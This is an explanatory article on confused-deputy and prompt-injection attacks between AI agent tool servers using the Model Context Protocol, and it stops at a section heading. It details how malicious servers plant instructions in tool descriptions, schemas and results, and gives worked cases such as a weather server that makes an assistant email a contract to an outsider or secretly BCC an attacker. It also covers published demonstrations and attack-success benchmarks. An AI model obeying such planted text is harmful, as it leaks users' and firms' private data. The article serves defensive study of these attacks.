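# Confused-deputy attacks between AI agent tool servers, and the defences of mutual attestation and destination-aware policy

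## Agents, tool servers and the confused deputy

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, together with the program that runs it. Tools let the model act outside the conversation, for example by reading a file, sending an email or looking up a forecast. They often come from several separate programs, called tool servers, and a different company may write and run each one. In a confused-deputy attack between tool servers, a server that has no access to the others gets the agent to use the agent's access to them. The term "confused deputy" comes from a 1988 article about an operating system, and means a program that uses its authority for a party that lacks that authority, because the program cannot tell whose request it is serving. The defences fall into two broad groups: mutual attestation, in which each side of a connection checks signed statements about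 the other before trusting it, and destination-aware policy, which limits where a call may send data or take effect.

### How a host, its model and its tool servers work together

Agents usually connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI services. The latest version dates from 28 July 2026, according to Granados's *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026).

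The official overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), calls the program in charge the host. Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code are hosts. The host runs the model, holds the credentials and sends the calls. It creates a separate component for each server, called a client, which keeps a connection to that server alone. The server may run on the user's machine or elsewhere on the network.

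The host sends each server a tools/list message, and the server returns a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description of what the tool does, and a schema for the inputs it accepts. The sample tool in the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), is named get_weather, has the description "Get current weather information for a location", and needs one input, a city name or zip code. The host merges the lists from all its servers into a single registry and places that registry in the model's context, the text the model works from when it produces its next output. Model Context Protocol's *Client Best Practices* describes how hosts with hundreds or thousands of tools can hold back some definitions until a task needs them.

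When the user makes a request, the model picks a tool and writes out its name and arguments. The host intercepts this output, identifies which server offers the tool, and sends that server a tools/call message. The server replies with text, which the host adds to the context. The model then either picks another tool or answers the user. Because the model chooses which tools to call, the specification describes them as "model-controlled". It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call, so unless the host adds its own checks, the model's output alone determines which server gets which call.

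Each server writes its own tool descriptions and results as free text, which enters the same context as the user's request and the text of every other server. The model chooses every call from this shared context, so one server's text can affect a call to another even though their connections are separate. The architecture page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) includes the principle that servers should not read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. Separate connections support this principle, since a server receives only what the host sends it. However, the NSA warns that servers with no direct link to each other can still receive information that the client shares freely.

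### The firm's assistant

Suppose a firm gives its employees an assistant whose host connects to three tool servers. The Mail server reads and sends messages from the employee's mailbox. The Files server searches, reads and writes documents in the firm's store. The Weather server, which an outside company runs, returns forecasts but is malicious. The three are peer servers, meaning tool servers that share one agent.

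The host holds a different credential for each server. For Mail and Files, it has separate access tokens, which an authorization server issued after the employee logged in and agreed. Each token lets the host do whatever the employee may do in that service. For Weather, it has an API key, a fixed secret string that identifies the firm as a customer and gives access only to forecasts. MCP supports both kinds of credential for remote servers and recommends obtaining tokens through OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing them. The model writes a tool's name and some arguments, and the host attaches the credential for that tool's server, so the model never handles the credentials itself.

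Real deployments are often less strict than this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identity. The rest run them on shared API keys (45.6%) or on credentials inherited from human users. An agent on a shared key may have more access than the person using it.

Suppose an employee asks whether Thursday will be dry enough for a site visit. Weather returns a forecast followed by an instruction for the assistant to fetch the latest client contract from Files and mail it to an address outside the firm. If the model follows that instruction, Files gets a valid token and returns the contract, and Mail gets a valid token and sends it. Weather never contacts either server. Text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if its user had written it is called prompt injection.

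### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy described the original confused-deputy case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). He calls it a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write files in its home directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL.

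One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing, and the operating system allowed the request because the compiler had its home files license. The debugging output overwrote Tymshare's billing records.

Every permission check passed, correctly under the system's own rules. The user could run the compiler and name an output file, and the compiler could write in SYSX. The system never checked whether the user could write to the billing file, because the request to write there came from the compiler.

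Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write output files in other directories, but people had good reasons to want their output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with proper access might want output in it. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL alone, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler each time a new one arrived. The code for debugging output was correct until the staff granted the license, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The general rule on when a program could open a file also kept growing, and it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors" the last time Hardy wrote it down.

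Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters". Its right to write statistics came from the license and its right to write debugging output came from whoever ran it, but it could not specify which right it was using for a given file. The engineers first tried a new system call for "switching hats", which let the compiler open the debugging file under the user's authority alone, so that a request for (SYSX)BILL would fail. This did not generalise, because some programs needed more than two hats and programs also held kinds of authority unrelated to files.

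### Ambient authority and the capability

The compiler's permission was a form of ambient authority, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) define in *Capability Myths Demolished* as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens when someone entitled to enter walks up to it. Unix files work this way. A program opens a file by giving the file's name, without presenting a credential, and the call succeeds or fails.

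Hardy's remedy is the capability, an object that both identifies a thing and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability to the statistics file, and the user would pass it a capability to the output file instead of the file's name. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability to pass, even if they know the file's name. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* give a modern Unix version, in which the program that launches the compiler opens the debug file under its own limited rights and passes the compiler the open file (a "file descriptor").

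An MCP call is much closer to Hardy's file name than to a capability. It consists of a tool name and some arguments, which any text in the context can mention. The authority comes from the token that the host attaches. Some servers also issue identifiers, or handles, for things like a shopping basket. For servers that authenticate their callers, the tools specification of the Model Context Protocol states that "a handle is a name, not a capability", and that the server should check the caller's rights on every call. Miller and colleagues warn that any design that sends names and rights through a system separately is likely to produce confused deputies when it recombines them. In the firm's assistant, Weather supplies the names (the contract, the outside address) and the employee's tokens supply the rights.

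Capabilities alone may not protect the assistant. The host already keeps a separate credential for each server, but it selects one according to which server the call is for, regardless of who wanted the call. Miller and colleagues themselves caution that separate keys help only if the program keeps track of what each key is for, and that a deputy that tries every key until one fits can still go wrong. Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could permanently tie each file to its purpose. A language model has no such division, because the same process turns the whole context, including both the employee's words and Weather's, into the next call.

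A capability limited to the specific document and recipient the task needed would still have stopped the theft. *AGENTCAP* (2026) is one recent attempt at capability-based authorization for running agents. But somebody has to decide which documents and recipients a task needs, and has to do so before untrusted text can influence the decision.

### A definition, and three cases that share the name

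Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces the confused deputy to four conditions. A privilege here is a pair (*o*, *r*) of an operation and a resource, such as writing and the billing file. There is a confused deputy when, for a requester *U*, a deputy *D* and some privilege (*o*, *r*):

1. *U* does not have (*o*, *r*);
2. *D* has (*o*, *r*);
3. *U* sends a request to *D*;
4. as a consequence of that request, *D* exercises (*o*, *r*).

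In Hardy's story, *U* is the user, *D* is the compiler, and the privilege is writing to (SYSX)BILL. The conditions require only that the party that caused an act differ from the party that had the right to perform it, so they can be met without a bug or a faulty check.

At least three different failures in agent systems meet these conditions, and all three go by the same name. In the firm's assistant, a peer server steers the agent. The requester is Weather, the deputy is the agent, and the privileges are reading the contract and sending mail as the employee. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to the same client as a trusted server for WhatsApp. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notifying the user or getting approval.

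Sometimes the user is the one who lacks permission. For example, an employee who is not allowed to see salaries asks an assistant that can query the whole payroll, and the assistant answers. Shared API keys make this easy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in which an agent without a permission passes its request to an agent that has it, and the second agent mistakes the request for an authorised instruction.

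The deputy can also be a tool server. Some tool servers act as OAuth proxies, which obtain access to an outside service on behalf of their clients. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the heading "Confused Deputy Problem" for a flaw that lets a malicious client get authorization codes from such a proxy without the user's proper consent. This flaw does not depend on a language model.

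Anyone choosing a defence has to know which of these failures it addresses. A definition that allows only the user as the requester catches the payroll case but finds nothing wrong with the theft of the contract, because the employee was entitled to read the contract and to send mail. Gallo's four conditions give opposite verdicts depending on who stands in the place of *U*:

| Condition | *U* is the employee | *U* is the Weather server |
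|---|---|---|
| *U* lacks the privilege | No | Yes |
| The agent has the privilege | Yes | Yes |
| *U* sends the agent a request | Yes, a question about Thursday | Yes, a sentence after the forecast |
| The agent exercises the privilege because of that request | No | Yes |

Gallo labels *U* "user", but the formal conditions allow any party with a set of privileges, including a server. The Weather attack also fits the definition of indirect prompt injection in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026): an agent follows instructions from an unauthorized source, and the resulting action does not match the user's objective. Basing access control on the user-only definition of the confused deputy is dangerous because the system would check the employee's rights, confirm that they were sufficient and allow the contract to be sent.

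There is some dispute over whether Hardy's idea fits prompt injection. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data after fetching web pages, uses the term but notes a difference. In the traditional case the doubt is over which party the deputy serves, while in prompt injection it is over what the user intended. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) keeps Hardy's two masters, who are now the human operator and whatever remote text or tool description the agent last retrieved. The two papers disagree over whether text can stand for a party making a request. The first view is reasonable for an anonymous web page but suits a tool server less well. Weather has an operator and an address, and the firm has an account with it and can write down what it may and may not do. The two-masters view is more useful here because a policy can then name Weather and limit what its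 text may cause.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three other ways agents differ from the compiler. The hostile request arrives as content in a document, an email or a tool's reply, rather than as an explicit call to an operating system. The deputy's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Authority passes through a chain of people, runtimes, sub-agents and services. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarises the outcome: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

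These differences matter most for the fourth condition, the causal one. At Tymshare, anyone could trace the damaging write back to the file name the user had typed. In the assistant, the context that produced the call to Mail contains both the employee's question and Weather's sentence, and an ordinary log of calls does not separate their contributions. Gallo proposes to authorize each step only against the rights of the request that caused it, but assumes trustworthy evidence of that causal link and leaves the means of producing it to a companion architecture. If the system traces the call to Weather, it correctly blocks the call, but if it traces the call to the employee, it allows the call whenever the employee's request covered reading files and sending mail, as many ordinary requests do.

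## How a malicious server steers an agent into misusing another

When Weather stole the client contract, it placed its instruction after a forecast, so the attack could start only once an employee asked about the weather. A malicious server can also plant its text earlier, in the list of tools it sends to the host. The text is then in the model's context before the employee types anything, and the model may act on it during a task unrelated to the weather.

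### One attack, message by message

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to email a colleague that Thursday's site visit starts at ten. *MCP-ITP* (2026), a study of attacks through tool descriptions, assumes an honest user, a trustworthy host and two servers, one hostile and one harmless. The same assumptions hold here, with Weather as the hostile server.

1. The host opens an encrypted connection to Weather and sends the firm's API key. The host checks the certificate for Weather's address, and Weather checks the key. Both checks pass because this really is Weather and the firm really is its customer.
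2. The host sends tools/list, and Weather returns a single forecast tool. The description starts normally, then gives a made-up technical reason for sending the latest client contract to an outside address before any other mail goes out. The host can check the format of the entry, for example whether the input schema is valid. The entry passes because the planted text is free text in a field meant for free text.
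3. The host adds the description to the context, next to the descriptions from Mail and Files. No access check runs, because nobody has tried to use anything yet.
4. The employee asks for the email to the colleague. The firm's login check passed earlier that morning, and correctly, since this is the employee.
5. The model calls Files to read the contract, and the host attaches the employee's token for Files. Files checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for Files, and that the employee may read this document. All of that is true.
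6. The model calls Mail with the outside address as the recipient and the contract as the text. The host attaches the employee's token for Mail, which checks it in the same way. The call passes because the employee may send mail and regularly writes to people outside the firm.
7. The model calls Mail again, this time to write to the colleague, and the same checks pass. The employee then gets a short confirmation that the message has gone out.

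Weather received one request for its tool list and no tool calls, so its own records contain nothing unusual.

Two more checks may run before the calls to Files and Mail. The firm may have a gateway, a program between the host and the servers that filters requests. The July 2026 revision of MCP requires each request over HTTP to carry its method and tool name in the headers, and Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that gateways can then authorize a call without parsing its body. The headers on the call that sends out the contract show only that the assistant is calling the tool for sending mail, which the firm permits.

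The host may also ask the employee to confirm each call. An attentive employee could then stop the theft, since a note about a site visit gives the assistant no reason to open a contract. But people who confirm dozens of calls a day tend to stop reading the requests. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, suspect that many users choose "always allow", according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*.

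The attack also fails if the model ignores the planted text.

### An extra call or a changed argument

Weather's text in this example causes two calls that nobody asked for. It could instead change a single argument without changing the sequence of calls. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), which tests MCP servers on email and document tasks, similarly distinguishes between how poisoned descriptions can affect which tool the agent selects and how they can affect the arguments it fills in.

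*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, gives an example that closely fits the firm's assistant. A weather server's tool contains a hidden instruction to blind-copy the attacker on every email the agent sends. When the user later sends a confidential report, the attacker receives a copy.

In this version the employee's request leads to one call to Mail, as it should. The colleague gets the right message, but the list of recipients includes an extra address. Shen and colleagues write that the logs would show only the legitimate email, which is true if the logs record only tool names. A log that keeps the full arguments would contain the added address.

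A rule that allows only the tools a task needs would catch the call to Files but miss the blind copy, because an email task does need Mail. A rule on recipients could catch both. However, an attacker who changes only an argument, as with the blind copy, gets whatever the employee happens to send, which may be just the time of a site visit, while an extra call to Files can fetch a document the attacker chooses.

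### Tool descriptions and schemas

Tool descriptions are useful to an attacker because the host loads them early and the model can read them throughout the conversation. Users often see only a tool's name or the first line of its description.

The main description is also just one of several fields that reach the model. A tool's schema contains titles, default values and a description for each input, and Shen and colleagues treat all of these as places where a server can put instructions. They cite researchers at CyberArk, a security company, who added a field that was not in the original tool definition and got the model to follow the instructions in it. A host that scans only the main description would miss instructions in the other fields.

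Planted text can stay inactive for a long time. *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (Trail of Bits, 2025) gives the example of a tool description containing an instruction that takes effect only when the user types a common phrase, such as "thank you". The model then sends the attacker the whole conversation up to that point. The trigger can also be a pattern that suggests valuable data, such as an API key or the name of an internal project. A short test of the server would probably not trigger the instruction.

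Servers can also attach annotations to their tools. These are statements about how a tool behaves, for example that it only reads data. A host might use them to decide which calls need the user's confirmation, so a malicious server could avoid the prompt by mislabelling its tool. Model Context Protocol (2026) recounts how the protocol's developers argued over this. Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The specification instead calls every annotation a hint, which clients must treat as untrusted by default, and lets each client decide how much weight to give it.

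### Tool results

The Weather server can plant text in a tool's result only in response to a question about the weather. But it can write a new result for each call after receiving the arguments, and can return honest forecasts to everyone except one customer. Approving the tool's definition gives no protection against this, because the definition doesn't contain the text that the tool will later return.

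Tool results also contain text from people who do not run the server. An honest Mail server returns strangers' emails to the employee, and an honest Files server returns documents that outsiders may have drafted. An attacker can therefore steer the agent through tool results without running a server, as Invariant Labs showed with GitHub.

### Colliding and look-alike names

Under MCP, tool names should be unique within a server but can repeat across servers, so Mail and Weather could each offer a tool named send_email. *MCPGuard* (2025), a study of vulnerabilities in MCP servers, warns that when names collide, the client may call the malicious tool. The MCP specification advises hosts to tell such tools apart, for instance by putting a server identifier in front of each name. It also warns against using a server's self-reported name for this, since two servers can report the same one.

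Prefixes do not help when tool names are similar but not identical. Shen and colleagues give the example of a genuine tool named create_support_ticket and a malicious one named generate_support_incident, whose description contains so many relevant terms that the model selects it instead.

If the model picks the false tool, the employee's message goes to Weather as an argument, with Weather's own API key attached. The agent never uses its right to send mail as the employee, so by Gallo's four conditions there is no confused deputy with respect to Mail. The attack is closer to impersonation, but it can lead to steering. *MCPGuard* describes malicious tools whose descriptions contain "global rules", such as one requiring the agent to call that tool before any other. A server called at the start of every task can put new instructions into every result.

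### Definitions that change after approval

Anyone who reviews Weather's tools before the firm connects to it sees only that day's list. The server can send a different list later, which is known as a rug pull. Under the specification, a server that has declared support for change notifications should tell connected clients when its list changes, but a malicious server can change the list without telling them. Shen and colleagues reported in March 2026 that current clients did not alert users when a definition changed.

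The specification forbids a server from varying its tool list between connections or as a side effect of other requests. It allows the list to depend on the caller's credentials, so that people with fewer rights see fewer tools. Honest servers need this, but it also means a reviewer with a separate account may not see the same list as the employees' assistant.

A server can change what its tools do without changing its tool list. *MCPShield* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to adjust their trust in servers, includes a test server with tools for forecasts and weather alerts. The tools work successfully at first, then start running malicious code under the same names at a random point between the fifth and fifteenth calls. Signed tool definitions can expose changes to the list but would not reveal this switch.

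### Sampling

MCP's sampling feature lets a server send a prompt to the host's model and receive the text it generates, so the server does not need a language model of its own. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of where MCP defences can be placed, describes a malicious server that uses sampling during a tool call to make the user's model secretly generate content for the attacker at the user's expense.

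Sampling requests may also put the user's data at risk. A server can use the includeContext option to ask the host to add context from that server or from all connected servers. The host returns the completion to the requesting server, so a host that granted Weather the "allServers" setting could hand over material from Mail and Files without calling either. A host can refuse such a request. The maintainers deprecated both settings in November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, *Deprecated Features*, 2026).

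The revision of 28 July 2026 deprecates the whole sampling feature. New software should not adopt it, and server developers should connect directly to a model provider instead. Sampling still works, and the maintainers have promised to keep it until at least 28 July 2027. A revision released on or after that date could remove it, but that would take a separate decision.

The July revision also changed how servers send sampling requests. Previously, a server could send one on its own initiative over an open connection. According to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the server now answers a call with an "input_required" result containing its request, and the host repeats the original call with the completion attached. Weather can therefore request sampling only in reply to a call from the host, which also makes it easier for the host to link the sampling request to the call that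 prompted it.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025), by Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, describes an attack that combined a poisoned tool description with a change made after the user approved the tool. The NSA's guidance mentions this case. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, and was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a server the researchers controlled.

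The malicious server offered one tool, which returned a fact of the day. Its description was harmless when the user approved it. The second time the server started, it sent a new description, and the client did not announce the change. The new description contained an instruction to change how the agent used the WhatsApp server's tool for sending messages, by replacing the recipient of any message with the attacker's number and appending the user's recent chats. It also gave a false technical reason for doing so.

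When the user next sent a WhatsApp message, the agent sent it to the attacker along with the chat history already in its context. The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool. Running the malicious server in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its code can reach, would not have prevented this, because the data left through the trusted WhatsApp server.

According to the NSA, the client exposed the messages without the user's approval, but in Invariant Labs' own account, Cursor asked the user to confirm the message before sending it. The dialog showed a phone number without a name, which is hard to check for anyone who relies on a contact list. The text appeared to be just "Hi" because a long run of spaces pushed the chat history out of view and Cursor hid the scrollbar. The user therefore approved the call without a fair chance to see its contents. The attack changed the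 arguments of a call the user wanted, so the confirmation request came when the user expected it.

The demonstration shows that the attack was possible with the software of early 2025. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer call the attack easy, but they do not report how many attempts they made or how many failed.

Beurer-Kellner and Fischer later added an experiment without a malicious server. The attacker only had to know the target's number and send a WhatsApp message, which reached the model when the agent listed the user's chats. The text that had worked in a tool description failed here until the researchers began the message with characters that imitated the end of a chat record, so that the rest appeared to be outside the message. The agent then leaked the user's contacts. The researchers suggest that tool results were harder to exploit because training may lead models to give results less authority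 than descriptions, and because results are less prominent in the context. They did not test either explanation.

### Hostile text through an honest server

A month later, Invariant Labs published *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), which describes an attack that used GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can usually report a problem with a public repository by filing an "issue", and the researchers filed one that contained instructions for an AI agent.

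The user in the demonstration had a public and a private repository and worked through Claude Desktop. When the agent read the issues in the public repository, it followed the planted instructions, collected information from the private repository, and put it in a pull request (a proposed change) on the public one, where anybody could read it.

The agent could reach the private repository because it worked under the user's account. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the attack did not rely on a bug in GitHub's server, and Milanta and Beurer-Kellner call the problem architectural.

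Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, explains the case with the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. GitHub's server provided all three on its own. In the firm's assistant, Files holds the private data, Weather supplies the malicious instructions, and Mail can send the data out. A reviewer who assessed each server separately could reasonably approve Files and Mail but miss the danger of connecting them to the same agent as Weather.

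The firm could prevent the WhatsApp attack by refusing to connect to the malicious server, provided it could recognise that server as malicious. The GitHub attack went through a genuine server whose software worked as intended, and the attacker needed only an ordinary GitHub account. Checking the identity of servers cannot stop this kind of attack, so the firm would have to limit what the agent may do with private data once it has read text from strangers.

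In August 2025, GitHub announced that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access keys (GitHub, 2025). This should stop an agent from publishing a credential. But much of what a company keeps in a private repository, such as a client's name or an unannounced plan, has no recognisable format to scan for and could still get through.

### A malicious server in real use

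Invariant Labs staged the GitHub and WhatsApp attacks as demonstrations, but surveys of MCP security sometimes present them as real attacks. Shen and colleagues list the GitHub case among "real-world incidents" and write that attackers planted the files. *MCPGuard* calls the WhatsApp case a real-world example and describes the WhatsApp server as the malicious one, although it was the trusted server that the agent misused.

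People installed a malicious server named postmark-mcp, according to InstaTunnel's *MCP Connector Poisoning* (2026), which credits the security company Koi Security with documenting the case. The package let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service, and had about 1,500 downloads a week. In September 2025, researchers discovered that one added line of code in version 1.0.16 sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to a domain the attacker controlled. The copied mail included password resets, invoices and internal memos, and the copying went on for days before anyone noticed.

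The agent passed postmark-mcp an email to send, as the user wanted, and the server's own code then added a recipient. The server did not steer the agent, there was no planted text, and no other server played a part. Postmark-mcp abused data that the user had chosen to give it, but it never sent the agent a request, so by Gallo's conditions there was no confused deputy either.

Shen and colleagues' weather server and postmark-mcp both give the attacker a blind copy, but the attacker's address appears in different places. The weather server steers the agent into including the address in the call that the host sends to Mail, so the host can inspect that call and block it. With postmark-mcp, the host sends a correct call, and the address appears only inside the server. A rule on recipients at the host would therefore stop the weather server's attack but not postmark-mcp's. However, postmark-mcp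 could copy only the mail that passed through it, while a server that steers the agent can reach whatever the agent can.

Attackers may have tried to steer agents outside the laboratory. Shen and colleagues cite community reports of poisoned tool descriptions in Smithery and Glama, two public registries of MCP servers. These reports are weaker evidence than a specific package and version would be, and they do not establish that an agent followed the text and caused harm.

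### The dispute over "protocol pivoting"

All the servers in the firm's assistant use MCP, but some agents use several protocols at once. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), for example, lets one agent delegate a task to another. In May 2026 the preprint *Protocol Pivoting* proposed a new class of attack on such systems. The attacker gets in through one protocol, then exploits the trust that the system extends from it to a second protocol to reach abilities that only the second offers.

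The preprint describes three scenarios. In the first, an attacker who starts in MCP gains privileges through A2A because the system implicitly trusts delegated tasks. In the second, a malicious agent impersonates another over A2A and uses that position to inject capabilities into MCP. In the third, text that arrives through one protocol influences what the agent does in another.

The case for a new category is that the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone. Suppose the firm checks every MCP call its assistant makes. If Weather's text leads the assistant to delegate a task over A2A, a second agent may make the harmful call with its own credentials, and the firm's check does not cover that call. The preprint therefore calls for a security framework that covers all the protocols together.

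Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher who has made this argument, thinks later discoveries support it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang repaired a flaw he had found in their MCP servers. In this flaw, called server-side request forgery, a server takes a web address from an agent and sends a request to it without checking where the address leads, so whoever steers the agent can reach internal systems through the server.

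In JPMorgan's case, one tool for fetching documents checked addresses against a list of permitted domains, while another tool on the same server fetched any address. Google's flaw received a high severity score of 8.0, and the fix included lists of allowed and blocked network addresses. Mohiuddin had predicted in May that if the problem was structural, teams that shared no code or owner would all make the same mistake.

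The opposing view is that this is ordinary prompt injection under a new name. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) classifies 14 attacks on multi-agent systems as prompt injection, including four that send hostile text in messages between agents. That classification could also cover text that crosses from one protocol to another, and the preprint itself describes its third scenario as a chain of prompt injections.

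The five repaired servers do not settle the matter in Mohiuddin's favour, because server-side request forgery needs only one agent protocol. It is a familiar flaw in web software, which Shen and colleagues list under "Traditional Web Vulnerabilities", citing an industry estimate that up to 30% of tested MCP servers have it. The flaw does create a confused deputy, because the server uses its own network access on behalf of whoever supplies the address. The repeated discoveries are good evidence that developers of MCP servers often trust addresses from agents, but they do little to show that attackers move between MCP and A2A.

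Much of the disagreement comes from classifying attacks by different features. "Prompt injection" refers to how the attacker gets the agent to act, and "protocol pivoting" refers to the boundary that the attacker's influence then crosses, so one attack can be both. The impersonation scenario is the strongest candidate for an attack that isn't prompt injection, since it could use a false identity with no planted instruction. For the other scenarios, "protocol pivoting" is useful mainly as a warning to firms that check each protocol separately.

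## How often the attacks succeed

Invariant Labs showed that a hostile server could make an agent misuse a trusted WhatsApp server, but did not report how often the attack failed. Other researchers have since repeated such attacks hundreds or thousands of times and reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieved their goal. Published rates range from zero to 100%, partly because the models differ and partly because researchers define success differently.

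### The same tools with and without MCP

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of attacks between servers. It used 847 attack scenarios, of which 710 were adapted from two existing test suites, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and 137 were written to cover sampling and attacks across servers. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, all models from 2024. Four of the five servers handled files, code repositories, databases and Slack messaging respectively, and the fifth was an adversarial server that the researchers built.

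For comparison, Maloyan and Namiot gave the models the same tools as direct function calls, without MCP. They kept the hostile text, the prompting and the network delay the same. Attacks across servers succeeded 61.3% of the time with MCP and 19.7% without it. For all attack types combined, the rates were 52.8% with MCP and 26.4% without it. Hostile sampling requests, which have no equivalent outside MCP, succeeded 67.2% of the time.

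The abstract says MCP raises attack success by 23–41%, but these figures are differences in percentage points, and the smallest difference in the results is 16.6 points, for hostile text in documents and other stored data. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the effect to MCP's lack of boundaries between servers, and use the results to argue for AttestMCP, their own extension of the protocol. But an agent that calls functions directly also collects every tool's output in one context, so it is hard to see why the same text should work three times as often through MCP. The experiment is better evidence that these attacks often worked on 2024 models than that MCP caused the difference.

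Attacks also succeeded more often as the number of servers grew. The success rate was 47.8% when the hostile server was the only one, 58.4% with two servers, 67.1% with three (as many as the firm's assistant has) and 78.3% with five. These figures mix different kinds of harm, because a lone server has no other servers to misuse. The paper's "cascade rate" is a closer measure of confused-deputy attacks, because it counts attacks that compromised the operations of other servers. It rose from 34.2% with two servers to 72.4% with five.

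The researchers added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The line told the model never to pass data between servers without the user's explicit confirmation. This lowered the cross-server rate only a little, from 61.3% to 47.2%. The line was just more text in the context, so the model could still follow the attacker's text instead.

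In November 2026, a VentureBeat article, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026), credited the 78.3% figure to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, but linked to a post by a different company, Cycode. The figure is in Maloyan and Namiot's results, and they cite Unit 42 only for an analysis of MCP attacks. The article does not mention the age of the models, so a reader could easily take the figure for a current one.

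### Servers that turn hostile after an honest start

*TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.5 Flash. Each agent used a single server, which returned genuine replies at first and began altering them after a certain number of calls. The benchmark has 360 tasks in finance, navigation, web browsing and code repositories, 40 for each of nine attack types. The researchers counted only sessions in which the agent received an altered reply. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer adopted the server's false value, and failed if the agent answered correctly or flagged the manipulation.

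On average, 69.5% of the attacks succeeded. GPT-5 did best, at 60.2%, and GPT-4.1 did worst, at 74.1%. The differences between attack types were much larger:

| Attack type | What the server does | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service denial | Returns nothing, or times out | 94.3% (GPT-5) | 100% (five models) |
| Metadata omission | Removes privacy or redaction notes from the data | 75.0% (Grok 4.3, Opus 4.8) | 100% (three models) |
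| Partial authorization failure | Reports success but leaves out limits on using the data | 70.0% (GPT-5) | 100% (four models) |
| Entity spoofing | Returns real data about the wrong company, place or project | 79.5% (GPT-4.1) | 94.6% (Qwen3.5 Flash) |
| Semantic reversal | Reverses the meaning, such as "in stock" to "out of stock" | 67.5% (GPT-5) | 100% (Opus 4.8) |
| Feature drift | Shifts the values a little further on each call | 68.6% (o4-mini) | 85.7% (GPT-4.1) |
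| Dependency hijack | Cuts the reply short, as if a service behind it had failed | 27.5% (Opus 4.8) | 90.0% (Grok 4.3) |
| Scope escalation | Tries to obtain secrets unrelated to the task, such as login keys | 5.3% (Qwen3.5 Flash) | 11.4% (Grok 4.3) |
| Cross-tool movement | Collects secrets in small pieces over many calls | 0% (GPT-5) | 54.8% (Opus 4.8) |

Most of the successful attacks gave the agent false or incomplete data. If Weather reports a dry Thursday when its forecast is rain, the employee gets a wrong answer, but the agent has not used any right that Weather lacks, so by Gallo's conditions there is no confused deputy. The theft of the client contract is closer to scope escalation and cross-tool movement, which most models resisted fairly well.

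Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that sabotage is the main practical threat and that attempts to extract data routinely fail, because models have been trained to resist instructions in tool output. Opus 4.8 does not fit this conclusion, since cross-tool movement succeeded against it more than half the time. That rate comes from at most 40 sessions, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the same attack never succeeded against GPT-5, an older model.

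The benchmark does not measure how often a hostile server steers an agent into misusing a peer, because no agent had a second server. The rates also do not establish the researchers' claim that a server's honest start is what makes the agent less suspicious, since every server in the table started honestly. Their monitor, SHIELD, uses the honest early calls to learn what normal replies look like, then blocks later replies that differ too much. It lowered the average attack success rate to 42.7%, but entity spoofing still succeeded 74.0% of the time, because genuine data about the wrong company looks normal.

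### Counting only confirmed side effects

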